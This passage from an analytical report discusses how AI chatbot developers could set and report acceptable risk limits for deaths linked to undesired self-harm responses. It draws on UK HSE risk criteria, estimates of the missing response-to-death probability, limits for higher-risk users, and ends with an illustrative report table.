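| 1 in 1,000 | 0.085 | 3.5 million |

GPT-5.4's production rate for self-harm, 3.7 per 100,000 turns, would be within the limit in the first two rows and exceed it in the other two. The limit in the last row is also below 1 in 200,000, the lowest rate OpenAI expects its simulation to measure. A developer could choose a low q to pass, so a report should show the result for several values of q and explain where each value comes from.

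The calculation also assigns the whole limit to one kind of harm. If the million-user-year limit must also cover deaths from wrong drug doses and from violence, each kind can have only part of it. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A report on a chatbot should state which kinds of death its limit covers.

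The conversion also leaves out deaths that follow a reply within the rules.

### Evidence for the missing probability

Comparing death rates between users and non-users wouldn't give a usable value of q. If the suicide rate is 10 per 100,000 a year, as in the illustration above, one extra death per million users raises the rate by only 1%. To detect a difference that small by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 160,000 suicides in each group, which means following 1.6 billion people per group for a year. Each group would be larger than ChatGPT's entire weekly user base. People who use chatbots also differ from those who don't, which could bias the comparison.

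A case-control study would need far fewer people. Researchers would compare users who had attempted suicide with similar users who had shown the same level of distress but made no attempt, checking how often each group had received an undesired response beforehand. Attempts are more common than deaths, so a study can include more of them, and researchers can use health records to find what share of attempts are fatal. Linking donated transcripts to health records with consent, as Morrin proposes, could provide the data.

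Such a study still couldn't prove cause and effect. People in the worst state may write the messages that models handle worst, so bad replies and suicide attempts could occur together even if the replies didn't cause the attempts. Gradual releases might help, because if a developer gave an improved model to randomly chosen users a month before everyone else, researchers could compare how the two groups fared in that month. They would have to look at outcomes more common than death, such as calls to a crisis line. The developer shouldn't delay a known safety fix just to run the experiment.

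Known cases can rule out some values of q. ChatGPT's users receive an estimated 35 million undesired responses about self-harm a year. If q were 1 in 100,000, those responses would cause about 350 deaths. If investigators established that 1,000 people who died after such responses in a year would have lived without them, q would have to be at least 1 in 35,000. A low count of known cases would be much weaker evidence that q is low, because coroners don't routinely read chat histories.

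Where data are missing, experts can estimate each step separately, such as how often people act on a reply and how often the act is fatal. Nuclear engineers have done this kind of calculation for decades, and their results still vary. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group critical of these studies, reported estimates that some events were 10 to 20 times as likely to damage the core at the Callaway plant as at Wolf Creek, which has the same design. If q were uncertain by a factor of 20, the acceptable rate of undesired responses would be too.

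Averaging over all undesired responses also hides large differences in severity. A reply that leaves out a crisis line number and one that describes a method to someone planning suicide may both break the rules, but the second is surely more dangerous. A developer should therefore count serious failures separately and use a higher q for them.

### One in a million for 1.2 billion people

If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users all used it throughout the year, a limit of one death per million user-years would permit 1,200 deaths a year. HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, would permit 120,000.

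HSE wrote its limits for Britain, where a risk of 1 in a million a year to everyone means about 70 deaths a year. It also recognised that a limit on individual risk isn't enough, because a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society won't accept.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many victims. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this from the chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks government ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. The limit doesn't fit most harm from chatbots, because 1,200 people who die separately in different countries aren't the victims of one accident. It could apply if a faulty update caused 50 deaths in a week, because those deaths would count as one event.

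The risk of a catastrophe is most naturally reported as a yearly probability for the whole deployment, but other industries don't share a single limit that a report could adopt. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

A regulator could also limit the yearly total of scattered deaths. If it allowed each company 100 a year, a chatbot with 1.2 billion users could have a yearly risk of at most 1 in 12 million per user. Such a limit becomes stricter as a product grows, and a company could object that its benefits grow as well. The limit would also treat companies unequally. Ten companies with 120 million users each could together cause 1,000 deaths, while one company with all 1.2 billion users could cause only 100. The regulator could avoid this by dividing one total among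 companies in proportion to their users, but then each company's share would change whenever a competitor grew.

A limit on total harm and a limit on individual risk can't replace each other. A small companion app could meet the limit on the total while being very dangerous to each of its users, and a popular product could meet the individual limit while causing thousands of deaths a year.

### Limits for people at higher risk

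An average of 1 in a million can also hide a high risk to a few users. If the whole risk falls on 1% of users, each of them has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's upper limit for the public. If it falls on 0.1%, their risk is 1 in 1,000, which HSE considers barely tolerable even for workers.

HSE describes a case from the late 1990s, when gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, a risk within the broadly acceptable range. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, who were often young, at higher risk than average. HSE responded by enforcing the rules and publicising the need for yearly checks.

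HSE also sets different criteria for new buildings near chemical plants. It advises against a significant development of ordinary housing if the risk of death is above 10 in a million a year. It applies other criteria to schools, hospitals and old people's homes. According to Koessler and colleagues, American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near such places.

A developer often doesn't know which users are teenagers or have a history of psychosis. It could instead define a group by what it can observe, such as accounts that probably belong to minors or users who have shown signs of suicidal planning. Both methods miss some people and require the developer to infer sensitive facts about its users.

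HSE often calculates the risk to a hypothetical person with stated characteristics, and a developer could do the same. For example, a 15-year-old who sends 100 messages a day sends 36,500 a year. At the average risk per message, this person's yearly risk would be 31 times that of someone who sends 1,170. Keeping that yearly risk below one in a million would require a limit of about 0.27 deaths per 10 billion interactions instead of 8.5. If suicidal thoughts also make each message more dangerous, the limit would have to be even lower.

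A strict limit can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because a company could meet it by ending every conversation that mentions suicide, a practice Morrin warns against.

### Benefits and harms avoided

HSE takes benefits into account. It notes that electricity kills a number of people in Britain every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. Koessler and colleagues likewise say that a regulator can allow more risk where the benefits are greater.

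Benefits and harms are difficult to put on one scale. Shipping regulators used figures from aviation to estimate how much benefit an industry should bring for each death it causes, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of a chatbot's benefit, because many people use it for free and a discovery made with its help may earn the developer nothing. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends cost-benefit analysis for decisions about deadly risks, but also asks officials to find out what worries the public and why.

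Lives saved are easier to compare with lives lost than other benefits are. Suppose a chatbot causes 1,200 deaths a year and prevents 3,000 by persuading people to seek help (invented numbers). It saves 1,800 lives overall, so banning it would be a mistake. But a report that gives only the net figure would hide 1,200 deaths, many of which the developer might prevent without losing the benefits. The deaths and the benefits also fall on different people. A medicine leaflet lists side effects even when the medicine saves far more people than it harms, and an AI report should likewise list the harms.

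A report has to apply the same standard of evidence to harms and benefits. A developer that demands a controlled study before it accepts that its chatbot caused harm can't count grateful messages as lives saved. A user who writes that the chatbot saved their life may be right, but the message doesn't prove it, just as a worrying transcript doesn't prove that the chatbot caused a death.

The figures also depend on what would have happened otherwise. Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the absolute increase in risk. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A developer could measure the increase against a world without AI, or against one in which people can use a competitor's model. With the second baseline, a dangerous model adds little risk if its rivals are equally dangerous, and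 every company could use this excuse at the same time. A report could give both comparisons, but a regulator should base its limit on the first, or the limit will loosen whenever the industry as a whole becomes more dangerous.

### A model report table

The numbers in the table below are invented but consistent with each other. They describe a chatbot with 10 million weekly users, who all use it throughout the year and send an average of 22.5 messages each per week.

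| Item | Example entry | Can developers fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | A reply that breaks the published rules on suicide and self-harm; each reply counts once | Yes |
| Model version and period | Version 3.1, January to December 2025 | Yes |
| Rate per 100,000 interactions | 4.0 (95% interval 3.1 to 5.1), from a random sample of 2 million | Yes |
| Share of users affected per week | 0.03%, or 3,000 people | Yes, by linking each account's messages for a week |
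| Share of users affected per year | 0.4%, or 40,000 people | No, this requires following users for a year |
| Rate among the heaviest users | 12 per 100,000 interactions (8.9 to 15.8) for the 1% who send the most messages in a week | Yes, from message counts per account |
| Yearly total | About 470,000 undesired responses (360,000 to 590,000) | Yes, from the rate and total traffic |
| Grader accuracy | Finds 85% of the events that human reviewers find; people checked every flagged reply | Yes, by having people label a sample |

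The event definition must state that the table counts undesired responses, not injuries. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*, which summarises a workshop of researchers, companies and policymakers, stresses the difference between harmful outcomes and the mechanisms that lead to them. It also calls for more standardised measurement. If two companies used the same event definition and sampling method, readers could compare their tables directly.

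The grader's accuracy affects most of the other rows. In this example, reviewers confirmed 68 undesired responses in the sample. Since the grader finds only 85% of undesired responses, the developer estimates that the sample contained 80, which gives the rate of 4.0 per 100,000. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for error in the 85% estimate, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger than the interval shows.

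A developer that replaces its model during the year can report a separate rate for each version, but the yearly share has to cover several versions because the same people use them one after another.

Only the yearly share requires a long study, but it can change the conclusion. If one undesired response in 100,000 causes a death, the 470,000 responses cause about 4.7 deaths a year. That is 0.47 per million user-years, less than half the illustrative limit. But all of these deaths occur among the 40,000 people who received such a response, a figure that comes from the yearly share. Their average risk is about 1 in 8,500, which is above HSE's upper limit for the public.
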